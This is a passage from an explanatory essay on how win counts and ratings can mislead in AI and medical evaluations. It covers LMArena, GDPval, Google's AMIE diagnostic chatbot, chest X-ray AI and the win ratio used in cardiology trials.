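| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Both deleted votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect ratings the most. If a model lost a matchup it had a 95% chance of winning, deleting that vote lowers its predicted wins by 0.95 without changing its actual wins, so its rating has to rise. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent lowers its predicted wins by only 0.5.

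This is a worst case, since the team searched for the votes that would do the most damage. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Even 10,000 votes between two evenly matched models would pin down the gap only to within about seven points either way. The basketball result is a useful comparison because few people would conclude from it that NBA results are meaningless. MT-bench's ranking was much harder to change, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, though it also had only six models to rank.

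Deliberate manipulation is another risk. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. They also cite *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere and several universities, which criticised LMArena for letting large developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Even if ten versions are equally good, with a standard error of 10 points on each rating, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

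LMArena and its creators have responded to some of these problems. The leaderboard now calculates a confidence interval for each rating and shows models as tied when their intervals overlap, so two nearly equal versions of GPT-4 would probably share first place. Several creators also helped write a paper on vote manipulation that proposes authentication, limits on voting speed, and checks for malicious votes. Some worked on Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a system that produces a different ranking for each request.

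Tied ranks are a clear improvement, but Huang's team found arenas where one model led outright under the interval-based rule and no longer did after the team removed a small share of the votes. Intervals also don't account for differences in what users want. In the earlier example, more votes would narrow the interval around A's 85-point lead, but Polish speakers would still prefer B.

### GDPval's comparison with professionals

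LMArena compares models with each other, so an employer can't tell from its ratings whether any of them is good enough for a job. GDPval compares models with human professionals.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on a computer, including lawyer, nurse, engineer and journalist. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and might involve producing a slide deck, a legal memo or a spreadsheet.

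The published win rates come from a smaller "gold" set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Graders from the task's occupation saw the request and the unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. OpenAI collected three attempts from each model at each task and had three people grade each attempt, which gives each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. The nine comparisons are not independent, because they all concern the same task. The 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is therefore between 2 points (if the comparisons were independent) and 7 points (if all nine always agreed).

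In the original test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated better than or as good as the human's. The first version of the paper described this as just over half, but Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected it to just under half. Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

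Two experts judging the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, compared with about half the time for random verdicts. The blinding was also imperfect, because graders could sometimes guess the source from the style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

As models' win rates against people approach 100%, an evaluator can compare the models with each other instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in GDPval-AA, its adaptation of GDPval, which uses Elo ratings like LMArena's. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that Sol should win about 56% of comparisons between the two. This decline might be hard to see in win rates against professionals if both models beat them on most tasks, but the Elo ratings don't show how either model compares with a person.

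### Ties and parity

GDPval's headline measure, "wins or ties", counts every tie as a win for the model. The table shows two imaginary systems that would both score 85% on it.

| Rule | System X: 55 wins, 30 ties, 15 losses | System Y: 80 wins, 5 ties, 15 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as wins | 85% | 85% |
| Ties count as half a win (LMArena's rule) | 70% | 82.5% |
| Ties left out | 79% | 84% |
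| Only outright wins count | 55% | 80% |

Counting ties as wins also puts parity above 50%. If two sides are equally good and tie on 30% of tasks, each wins 35% outright and gets a win-or-tie rate of 65%. At the same tie rate, a model that scored 55% would be worse than the professionals, because it would win 25% of tasks and lose 45%.

Counting ties as wins makes sense for an employer who wants the same quality at a lower price, but someone who wants better work than people produce needs the share of outright wins. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately would serve both.

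### How GDPval weights its tasks

The gold set has five tasks for each of 44 occupations, so every occupation has the same weight, however many people work in it. OpenAI used total wages to choose the occupations but not to weight the results. Each task also counts equally, although the estimated value of the work ranges from $13 to $4,114, with a median of $175 and a mean of $398.

This matters because the models did best on tasks that take less than two hours, and worse as tasks got longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of 150 small tasks worth $150 each, and on 60% of 70 large ones worth $930 each. The average task value is the same as GDPval's. The model succeeds on 80% of the tasks, but these make up only 68% of the total value.

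The format of the work also has a large effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Claude's strength was appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A grader's overall preference combines these qualities, so a good-looking document with a wrong number can beat a plain one that is correct.

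The tasks are also more neatly defined than most real work. OpenAI acknowledges that the test doesn't cover jobs that require building up context or going through several drafts. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Severe failures and the cost of not checking

Losses in GDPval vary widely in severity. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. About half were acceptable but weaker than the human's work. In 23% of cases, the new raters preferred the model's work. About 29% were bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic losses, about 3% of all losses, were errors such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or advice that would cause physical harm.

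GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and nearly 2% were catastrophic. A model that loses less often should produce fewer catastrophic deliverables, but the headline score can't show whether these fall at the same rate as other losses.

The paper does estimate costs, assuming that a professional checks everything. If M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, H the cost of having a person do the task and w the model's success rate, then the expected cost of trying the model once and redoing any failure is

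cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, H was $361 and R was $86, while M was less than a dollar for GPT-5, so using the model saves money only if w is above about 24%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have increased costs, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have reduced them by about 15%. The paper defines w as the share of outright wins, but 39% is almost the same as the win-or-tie rate that OpenAI later gave for GPT-5. The calculation therefore probably counts ties as successes, which seems right for this purpose.

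The formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as the GDPval paper acknowledges. A model that wins or ties 80% of the time, costs $1 per task and has the same mix of losses as GPT-5 would on average lose 20 of every 100 tasks, with 5.2 of those losses bad and 0.6 catastrophic. Suppose that each bad deliverable costs $1,000 if nobody catches it, and that the professionals make no such errors.

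| How the employer gets 100 tasks done | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Professionals do everything | $36,100 |
| Model, with a professional catching and redoing every loss | $15,920 |
| Model unchecked, each catastrophe costs $10,000 | $11,300 |
| Model unchecked, each catastrophe costs $50,000 | $35,300 |
| Model unchecked, each catastrophe costs $200,000 | $125,300 |

The model wins or ties 80% of the time in every row that uses it. If nobody checks its work, it costs far less than the professionals when its catastrophic mistakes cost little, but over three times as much when each one leads to a $200,000 lawsuit. The two cost the same when each catastrophic mistake costs about $51,000. Checking the model's work saves money once each one costs more than about $18,000.

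Real reviewers will miss some errors, as the graders' frequent disagreements suggest. If they missed one in ten losses of every kind, and each catastrophe cost $200,000, the checked model would cost about $27,700. That is still less than the professionals cost, but most of the savings would be gone.

The assumption that professionals never make such errors biases the comparison against the model. If professionals made bad and catastrophic mistakes at the same rates, the unchecked model would be cheaper no matter how much a catastrophe cost. The second group of experts rated only GPT-5's losses, not the human deliverables, so an employer can't use GDPval's severity figures to work out how much extra risk comes with replacing a person.

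## AMIE's 30 of 32 axes against primary care doctors

GDPval's graders gave one overall verdict on each piece of work. When Google tested its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, against primary care doctors, specialist physicians rated each consultation on 32 axes. AMIE's ratings were significantly better than the doctors' on 30 of them.

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat, then suggests possible diagnoses and next steps. Tu and colleagues built the version in the 2025 study on PaLM 2, a Google language model that is now several generations old. They trained it on medical exam questions, summaries of doctors' notes, about 89,000 transcripts of real appointments, and simulated consultations in which AMIE played both doctor and patient. Another copy of AMIE criticised the simulated doctor's questions and bedside manner, and the doctor then repeated the consultation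 with the same patient.

### The consultations and the raters

The study followed the format of an objective structured clinical examination, in which medical students see actors who play patients. Tu and colleagues used 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the UK. In each one, an actor had two text consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 doctors. The order was random, and nobody told the actor which was which. AMIE and the doctor then each listed three to ten possible diagnoses and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up.

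The actors rated the conversations on 26 axes, and AMIE did significantly better on 25. Three specialists in the relevant field rated both consultations on the other 32 axes, and the team used the median of their scores. The specialists saw the transcript, the diagnoses and recommendations, and an answer key.

The significance tests treat the 159 scenarios as independent, but each doctor handled about eight of them. If consultations by the same doctor tended to be similarly good or bad, with a correlation of 0.2, the 159 consultations would carry about as much information about doctors in general as 67 consultations by 67 different doctors. Large leads would still be statistically significant after accounting for this, but narrow ones might not be.

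### What the 32 axes measure

The axes that Tu and colleagues list in their supplement fall into six groups by subject.

| Subject | What the specialists rated | Axes | AMIE significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | Symptoms, past illnesses, family history, medication | 6 | 6 |
| Explaining | Accuracy, clarity, structure, completeness, professionalism | 6 | 6 |
| Relationship | Empathy, understanding concerns, responding to emotions | 6 | 6 |
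| Diagnosis | Whether the list of possible diagnoses was suitable and complete | 3 | 3 |
| Judgement and planning | Tests, treatment, follow-up, whether to refer the patient for more urgent or in-person care | 8 | 7 |
| Avoiding errors | No unsuitable tests, no unsuitable treatments, no made-up facts | 3 | 2 |

The two axes AMIE didn't win were escalation, which is the recommendation about more urgent or in-person care, and the absence of made-up facts. On the actors' list, the one axis it didn't win was acknowledging mistakes, which applied in only 46 of the 159 cases.

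The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), had reported slightly fewer wins, with 28 of the 32 axes rated by specialists and 24 of the 26 rated by actors. It used 149 scenarios. The published study added ten from Canada, all about patients with no new disease to worry about, such as someone whose headaches came from lack of sleep and have stopped.

The team apparently added these scenarios because a peer reviewer objected. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the study, the reviewer wrote that the study's greatest limitation was its assumption that every patient is ill. The reviewer noted that in primary care, well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms is ruling disease out. Even with the additions, only 13 of the 159 scenarios (8%) describe someone without a new disease. AMIE's diagnoses also looked better on the ten new scenarios, but that is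 too few to establish a difference.

Ten extra scenarios shrink the standard error by only about 3%, so the two axes that AMIE gained on the specialists' list had probably been close to significance already, unless the team also changed its analysis. AMIE's share of wins on that list rose from 88% to 94% with very little new evidence.

### Overlapping axes and the halo effect

Several of the axes measure nearly the same thing, so the thirty wins are weaker evidence than thirty separate confirmations would be. The specialists judged the list of possible diagnoses three times. They rated the explanations on five qualities, and again for "providing information". The actors' axes overlap even more. The specialists gave one rating for building a relationship with the patient, but Tu and colleagues split that into a checklist for the actors, with separate items for building rapport, showing interest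 in the patient as a person, and expressing care.

Even axes with different subjects are linked, because the same three people rated all 32 after reading the same consultation. A rater who forms a good general impression tends to give higher marks for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. A small halo effect could give AMIE a statistically significant lead on every axis. Suppose it adds 0.3 points to AMIE's rating on every five-point axis, and the gap between AMIE and the doctor varies from case to case with a standard deviation of one point. With 159 cases, the standard error is 0.08 points, so AMIE would lead by almost four standard errors on every axis, even if it had no real advantage on any of them.

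Tu and colleagues do not report how strongly the axes were correlated, so readers cannot calculate how many independent axes the 32 are equivalent to. If the correlation between wins on any two axes were 0.5, the 32 would be equivalent to about two independent axes.

AMIE won all six axes for history-taking, but one of the team's experiments suggests that a halo effect may have influenced those ratings. When AMIE made diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' consultations, it did about as well as it had with its own consultations. The team concluded that AMIE and the doctors were about equally good at getting information from patients, and that AMIE was better at interpreting it. The specialists may have rated AMIE's questions more generously because they had seen its better diagnoses. They may also have given credit for details that good practice requires but that didn't affect the diagnosis,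 such as a full family history.

Writing style could also have raised many ratings at once. AMIE's replies were longer and more structured than the doctors', and Tu and colleagues suggest that this made AMIE seem to have spent more time on each patient. AMIE's developers had also instructed it to revise each reply to show empathy and use a clear format. Tu and colleagues concede in the supplement that the difference in style limited how well the raters were blinded to who wrote each reply.

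### High agreement between raters

The first version of the paper didn't say how well the specialists agreed with one another, which the same reviewer called a major weakness. The team then added a statistic called Randolph's kappa. For a question with two possible answers, it is

κ = 2 × (share of pairs of raters who agree) − 1

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.6 on 31 of the 32 axes, which the team describes as substantial or almost perfect agreement, and 0.51 on the remaining axis, asking about medication.

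The high kappa values are less reassuring than they look. The question was whether the rater had scored AMIE at least as high as the doctor, so ties counted in AMIE's favour. If each specialist answered yes in 95% of cases, chosen at random, two specialists would still agree 90.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.81. The high values do show that specialists rarely preferred the doctor, but not that they agreed about which of AMIE's consultations were better. They also provide no information about the halo effect, which concerns agreement between axes.

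### The axes closest to patient harm

Twelve of AMIE's 30 wins were for how it explained things and related to the patient. These skills matter because a patient who doesn't understand or trust the advice may not follow it, but mistakes in them are usually easier to correct than a missed heart attack.

AMIE's advantage in diagnosis is important and fairly well supported. Its first-choice diagnosis was right significantly more often than the doctors', even when only exact matches with the answer key counted, so a halo effect is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The comparison is less fair for long lists of diagnoses, because the doctors named only about five on average. AMIE had a clear lead in respiratory and internal medicine, but no lead in the 15 scenarios on obstetrics, gynaecology and urology.

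The four axes closest to direct harm are escalation, unsuitable tests, unsuitable treatments and made-up facts, and AMIE won two of them. Tu and colleagues call it "non-inferior" on the axes it didn't win, but failing to find a difference doesn't show there isn't one. Suppose doctors wrongly keep 1% of patients away from urgent care and AMIE does so for 3%. In 159 scenarios, that would be about two cases for the doctors and five for AMIE, a difference that a statistical test would usually miss. To show non-inferiority, researchers need to decide in advance how much worse AMIE could acceptably be, then rule out any larger gap.

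The missing win doesn't mean that AMIE was careless about escalation. In one sample transcript from the supplement, an actor playing a patient described chest pain that had spread to her left arm two hours earlier. The cause was probably angina or a heart attack. The doctor told her to go to the emergency room if the pain came back, while AMIE urged her to get an in-person examination immediately, which was much safer advice. For a real patient, that difference could matter more than all the ratings for clarity and structure combined.

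### Who the raters and patients were

The reviewer who objected to the lack of healthy patients also questioned the choice of specialists as raters. Specialists mostly see people who are already likely to be ill, so they may reward a long list of serious diagnoses and a full set of tests, whereas a good primary care doctor often waits to see what happens. A system that gives every worried user ten possible diseases could cause a lot of anxiety and unnecessary testing.

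The other main concern was that actors describe symptoms more clearly than many patients do. At the same reviewer's insistence, the published paper includes an experiment using AI-simulated patients with different personalities. AMIE did well with chatty patients and worriers, but its diagnoses were significantly less accurate when the patient had poor English. None of the 58 axes would have shown this, because each one averages over all the patients.

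Tu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that the study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice", mainly because doctors rarely hold live consultations by text. The doctors had only two practice sessions and had to work without tone of voice or body language.

### Images, repeat visits and video

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes Google's test of a newer version of AMIE on a harder task, which included interpreting skin photos, heart traces and medical documents during a chat. This version did better than primary care doctors on 29 of 32 axes in 105 scenarios. That is almost the same as the earlier 30 of 32, but the task was quite different, so comparing the counts gives little indication of whether AMIE had improved.

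*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) compared AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 cases, each with three visits. Omnicuris, a medical education site, lists the paper as a June 2026 publication in *Nature*. The doctors did not outperform AMIE in any domain, and AMIE's plans followed clinical guidelines more closely at every visit. That is useful, but AMIE draws on the guidelines when it makes its plans, so one would expect it to do well on that measure. Specialists who compared the two sides' reasoning about treatment preferred AMIE's significantly more often, but about half of the comparisons were ties.

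The most informative of these studies, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), dealt with the objection to text chat by having AMIE and ten doctors see patient-actors by video in 100 scenarios. The 20 evaluators were primary care doctors this time, not specialists. They scored each consultation against a 20-point checklist written for that case, which should reduce the halo effect because many of the points are specific things that AMIE or the doctor either did or didn't do.

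AMIE scored 83% on the checklists and the doctors 68%. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, and the doctors' in 77%. AMIE's largest lead was in guiding patients through a physical examination (72% against 39%), perhaps because doctors are used to examining patients in person.

In the text study, the actors had preferred AMIE on almost everything, including empathy. The main results of the video study cover six of their criteria, and AMIE was significantly better on only two, assessing the condition and explaining it. The differences on the other four were not significant, including those on empathy and addressing concerns, though the actors leaned towards the doctors on building rapport and partnership. The scenarios, doctors and version of AMIE had also changed, so the switch to video may not be the only reason AMIE's lead shrank. But the results suggest that text chat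 had exaggerated AMIE's advantage in bedside manner much more than its advantage in diagnosis.

The doctors were still at a disadvantage because the researchers asked them to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which had no face. They were also fairly inexperienced, with an average of 4.5 years in practice after training. AMIE missed some visual cues, such as an actor moving the wrong knee, and sometimes failed to mention warning signs that should send a patient to hospital.

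### Real patients at a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE on patients with real symptoms. One hundred people with urgent care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, while a physician watched. Ninety-eight of them then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner as planned. *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

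Physicians who didn't know the source compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians.

| Rating | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the possible diagnoses | No significant difference | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | No significant difference | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | Clinicians better | 0.003 |
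| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Clinicians better | 0.004 |

AMIE's win share was therefore zero out of five, compared with 30 out of 32 in the first study. Much of the drop probably comes from a change in the opponent. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical records, and many had also read AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think having only the chat led AMIE to consider more diagnoses and so suggest more tests, which would explain its poor ratings for cost and practicality.

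The team also removed some of AMIE's advantages in style by cutting both lists of diagnoses to the same length and using another AI model to put the plans into a standard format. This worked only partly. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

The axes changed too. None of the original 32 covers cost or practicality, although one covers unsuitable tests. The specialists in the first study might have preferred the doctors on cost and practicality if they had been asked to rate them.

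AMIE's diagnoses were still good for a system with so little information. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. The study gives no equivalent figure for the clinicians. A fair one would be hard to produce because no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and in those cases the reference was often the clinician's own opinion.

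Real patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had, especially on trust. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Actors are poor substitutes for patients on this question because they have no private medical information at risk. The physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four qualities that both groups rated, including empathy. A specialist's empathy rating is therefore weak evidence of how a patient felt.

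The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 chats for safety reasons, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The preprint lists three times a supervisor stepped in to clarify or correct something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a summary of the published version, reports up to six. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises when a real patient needs emergency care. That skill is closely related to one of the two axes AMIE did not win in the first study.

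### The case for rating many axes

Tu and colleagues argue that a consultation has too many parts for one measure. A doctor can diagnose correctly but explain the diagnosis badly, or be kind and thorough but recommend the wrong drug. The researchers took most of their axes from criteria that examiners and regulators already use for doctors. This is a clear improvement on earlier studies of medical chatbots that asked raters about "fluency" or "human likeness".

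This is a good argument for collecting 32 ratings, but not for adding them up. A reader learns more from the six groups in the table above, especially if the developer also gives the size of each difference. Researchers could easily make the groups more independent by having different raters score different groups, and by having those who judge the history-taking do so before they see the diagnosis.

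The Boston study is a good example of why separate ratings are useful. The physicians there found the two sides' plans about equally good overall. Only their answers to separate questions showed that AMIE's plans were less practical and less cost-effective, a weakness its developers can now try to fix.

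## Chest X-ray findings and clinical trial outcomes of unequal gravity

A radiologist checks a chest X-ray for many findings, some far more dangerous than others. In a tension pneumothorax, air trapped around a collapsed lung pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, which can quickly kill the patient. A mild sideways curve of the spine (scoliosis) usually needs no treatment. If an evaluator counts the findings on which an AI system beats radiologists, a win on either of these adds one to the count.

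### 117 of 124 chest X-ray findings

The best-known count of this kind comes from Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray*. They tested a system from Annalise.ai, which also funded the study. The system's developers had trained it on 821,681 images. Twenty radiologists reviewed X-rays from a set of 2,568 cases twice, three months apart, once with its help and once without.

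The team measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model's average AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.713 for the unassisted radiologists. It was significantly more accurate than they were on 117 of the 124 findings it could predict (94%). On the other seven it was "non-inferior", meaning the team could rule out an AUC more than 0.05 below the radiologists'. The team used the same 0.05 margin for every finding, although a shortfall of that size matters much more for a tension pneumothorax than for a curved spine.

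The maker's *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024), which covers a later version, also lists 124 findings. They include tension pneumothorax and lung masses, but also scoliosis, breast implants and nipple shadows. At least seven describe how the picture was taken, such as "patient rotation" and "overexposed". Radiologists rarely have reason to record a nipple shadow, so findings like these probably lowered the radiologists' average.

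The guide also says that the product isn't intended to provide a direct diagnosis and that clinicians must review its output alongside the X-ray, so the relevant comparison for a hospital is between radiologists with and without the system. With its help, their AUC rose to 0.808, and they improved significantly on 102 of 127 findings (80%). Another 19 results were non-inferior, and the other six were presumably inconclusive. The 80% is less impressive than the 94%, but it measures the product as hospitals use it.

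The model did very well on tension pneumothorax, the gravest finding. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), the same team reported an AUC of 0.997 for tension pneumothorax and 0.981 for simple pneumothorax. They also checked whether the model had learned to recognise chest drains instead of trapped air, a known problem. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so a model that relies on drains can fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. This model did no worse on patients without drains. However, the test set had only 49 cases of tension pneumothorax and came from the same population as the training data.

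### Chest X-ray AI in hospitals

British hospitals have used the Annalise system since 2022, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Annalise Enterprise CXR* (2024). The largest recent trial tested a different product, Qure.ai's qXR. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital groups. The AI read every image, and radiologists could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days it also moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue.

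Prioritisation cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. It made no significant difference to the time until a CT scan (a median of 53 days either way) or a lung cancer diagnosis (44 days with it and 46 without). Woznitza and colleagues think hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. The trial didn't compare AI with no AI, so it provides little evidence on whether the system helps radiologists spot more cancers, though there were some signs that it could. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the AI had flagged something on an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal. The median time to diagnosis for these patients was 106 days, compared with 38 when both had reported an abnormality.

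Experts then reviewed most of the X-rays where the AI disagreed with the radiologist's report. Their results show how much misses can vary in seriousness.

| Finding | Missed by the AI | Later diagnosed with lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged hilum (the root of the lung) | 169 | 33 (20%) |
| Nodule | 343 | 20 (6%) |
| Opacity | 1,395 | 9 (0.6%) |
| Enlarged heart | 799 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Pneumothorax | 3 | 0 |

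The AI didn't miss all of these cancers, because it often flagged something else on the same X-ray. But patients whose abnormal hilum it missed were about 40 times as likely to have lung cancer as patients whose enlarged heart it missed. Cancer can't be the only measure of gravity, because a pneumothorax (last row) is dangerous in itself.

A hospital that wants the Annalise system to reorder its X-ray queue has to decide which findings are urgent. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, describe how Greater Manchester did this before switching the feature on. Clinical leads and the supplier first sorted the 124 findings into critical, high and standard priority. The team, which included an Annalise employee, then ran the system silently on 13,802 routine X-rays and on X-rays from 1,282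 patients with known lung cancer.

Treating all 41 high-priority findings as urgent would have flagged 97% of the cancers, but also 38% of routine X-rays. Clinicians cut the list to 32, which missed another 18 cancers but flagged only 22% of routine X-rays. The team chose and tested the list on the same patients, so it may do worse on other patients.

Clinical judgement mattered because ranking findings by statistics alone would have placed some harmless ones too high. Kyphosis, a forward curve of the spine, was more common in the cancer patients, but only because they were about 12 years older on average.

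The figure of 117 out of 124 also doesn't show how the model did on the 41 findings that the Manchester ranking classed as high-priority. If the 2021 list was the same, the model could have won anywhere from 34 of them (83%), if all seven findings it didn't win were high-priority, to all 41 (100%), if none were.

### The win ratio

Clinical trials have a similar problem. Heart trials often combine several bad outcomes into one measure, usually the time until the first of them happens. A hospital stay then counts as much as a death, and a death that follows a hospital stay doesn't count at all. In one large trial of the heart failure drug empagliflozin, this measure left out 148 deaths from cardiovascular disease, about a third of the total.

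Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012), in *The win ratio*, proposed a method that respects gravity. The researchers rank the outcomes in advance, then compare each treated patient with each control patient. If one died first during the time that both were under observation, the other wins. If death doesn't decide the pair, they compare the next most serious outcome, such as time to a hospital stay, and so on down the list. A pair that nothing separates is a tie. With N_W wins for the treatment and N_L losses,

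win ratio = N_W / N_L

Suppose a trial follows three treated patients (T1 to T3) and three controls (C1 to C3) for a year. A symptom score difference of less than five points counts as a tie.

| Patient | Death | First hospital stay | Improvement in symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Month 8 | None | – |
| T2 | None | None | 20 points |
| T3 | None | None | 15 points |
| C1 | None | Month 5 | 5 points |
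| C2 | None | None | 5 points |
| C3 | None | None | 18 points |

Comparing T1, T2 and T3 with each of the three controls gives nine pairs. T1 loses all three of his because he died. T2 and T3 each beat C1 because they stayed out of hospital, beat C2 on symptoms, and tie with C3.

| Level | Pairs that reach it | Wins | Losses | Still tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Hospital stay | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
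| Symptoms | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The win ratio is 4/3, or 1.33, which favours the treatment even though the only death was in the treated group.

### Ties, net benefit and win odds

The win ratio leaves out ties. Two related measures include them. Net benefit, which comes from a more general method called generalized pairwise comparisons, is the difference between wins and losses as a share of all pairs. (Net benefit in decision curves is a different quantity.) Win odds give half of each tie to each side. With N_T ties among N pairs,

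net benefit = (N_W − N_L) / N

win odds = (N_W + N_T/2) / (N_L + N_T/2)

In the example, net benefit is 1/9, or 11%, and the win odds are 5/4, or 1.25.

The choice matters most when ties are common. The PARTNER trial compared standard care with a new way of replacing heart valves in very ill patients, and only 11.7% of pairs tied. The second row of the table shows an imaginary trial in which serious events are rare.

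| Trial | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win ratio | Net benefit | Win odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | 57.5% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 1.87 | 26.8% | 1.73 |
| Imaginary trial | 6.5% | 3.5% | 90% | 1.86 | 3.0% | 1.06 |

The win ratios are almost identical, but the treatment in the second trial changes the result of far fewer comparisons. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) warns that leaving out many ties can exaggerate a treatment's effect, and presents win odds as an alternative. In *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (2024), Pocock, Gregson and colleagues instead recommend publishing net benefit, which they call the win difference, next to the win ratio, and they think win odds lack insight.

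Win odds always equal (1 + net benefit) / (1 − net benefit), so they give no information beyond net benefit. They are also harder to interpret.

### Minor outcomes and the TRILUMINATE trial

Ranking death first gives it priority within each pair, but not in the total. If 5% of patients in each group die, at least one patient has died in only about 10% of pairs, and the other 90% are compared on the next outcome. *Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (2026) makes the general point that an outcome's influence depends on how many pairs are still tied when they reach it, and therefore on how rare the more serious events are. A win on symptoms also counts as much as a win on survival, which Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) list among the "fallacies" in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*.

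This happened in TRILUMINATE, a trial of a clip that repairs a leaking heart valve. Pocock and colleagues describe an analysis of 350 patients that ranked three outcomes: death or valve surgery, then hospital stays for heart failure, then an improvement of at least 15 points on a 100-point quality-of-life questionnaire. After a year the win ratio was 1.48, a statistically significant result in the clip's favor. The net benefit at each level was as follows.

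| Outcome | Net benefit of the clip |
|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | +0.8% |
| Hospital stays | −3.0% |
| Quality of life | +14.4% |
| Overall | +12.1% |

The whole benefit came from quality of life, the outcome most open to bias because patients knew whether they had received the clip. Feeling better is still a real benefit, but someone who saw only the 1.48 and knew that the trial ranked death first could easily conclude that the clip saves lives.

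A longer list of outcomes makes this more likely. DAPA-MI tested the drug dapagliflozin in 4,017 people who had had a heart attack. Deaths and hospital stays for heart failure proved too rare for the planned analysis, so the researchers switched to a list of seven outcomes that ended with weight loss. The win ratio was 1.34, which was highly significant, but weight loss contributed by far the most to this result, and the drug had no clear effect on the original measure. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the analysis captured a meaningful benefit.

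They defend the method when researchers use it well. In PARTNER, survival alone contributed 18.6 of the 26.8 points of net benefit, and the win ratio counted 61 deaths that a time-to-first-event analysis would have missed because each came after a hospital stay. They argue that the win ratio rightly shows a smaller effect than the usual analysis when a treatment helps only with lesser outcomes. This is a fair reply for short lists of serious outcomes, but it doesn't help much when the last item on the list decides most of the pairs.

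### Length of follow-up and ignored margins

The result also depends on how long the trial lasts. If 5% of the surviving patients die each year, death can decide about 10% of pairs after one year and 40% after five. The lesser outcomes therefore lose influence over time, even if the treatment works equally well throughout.

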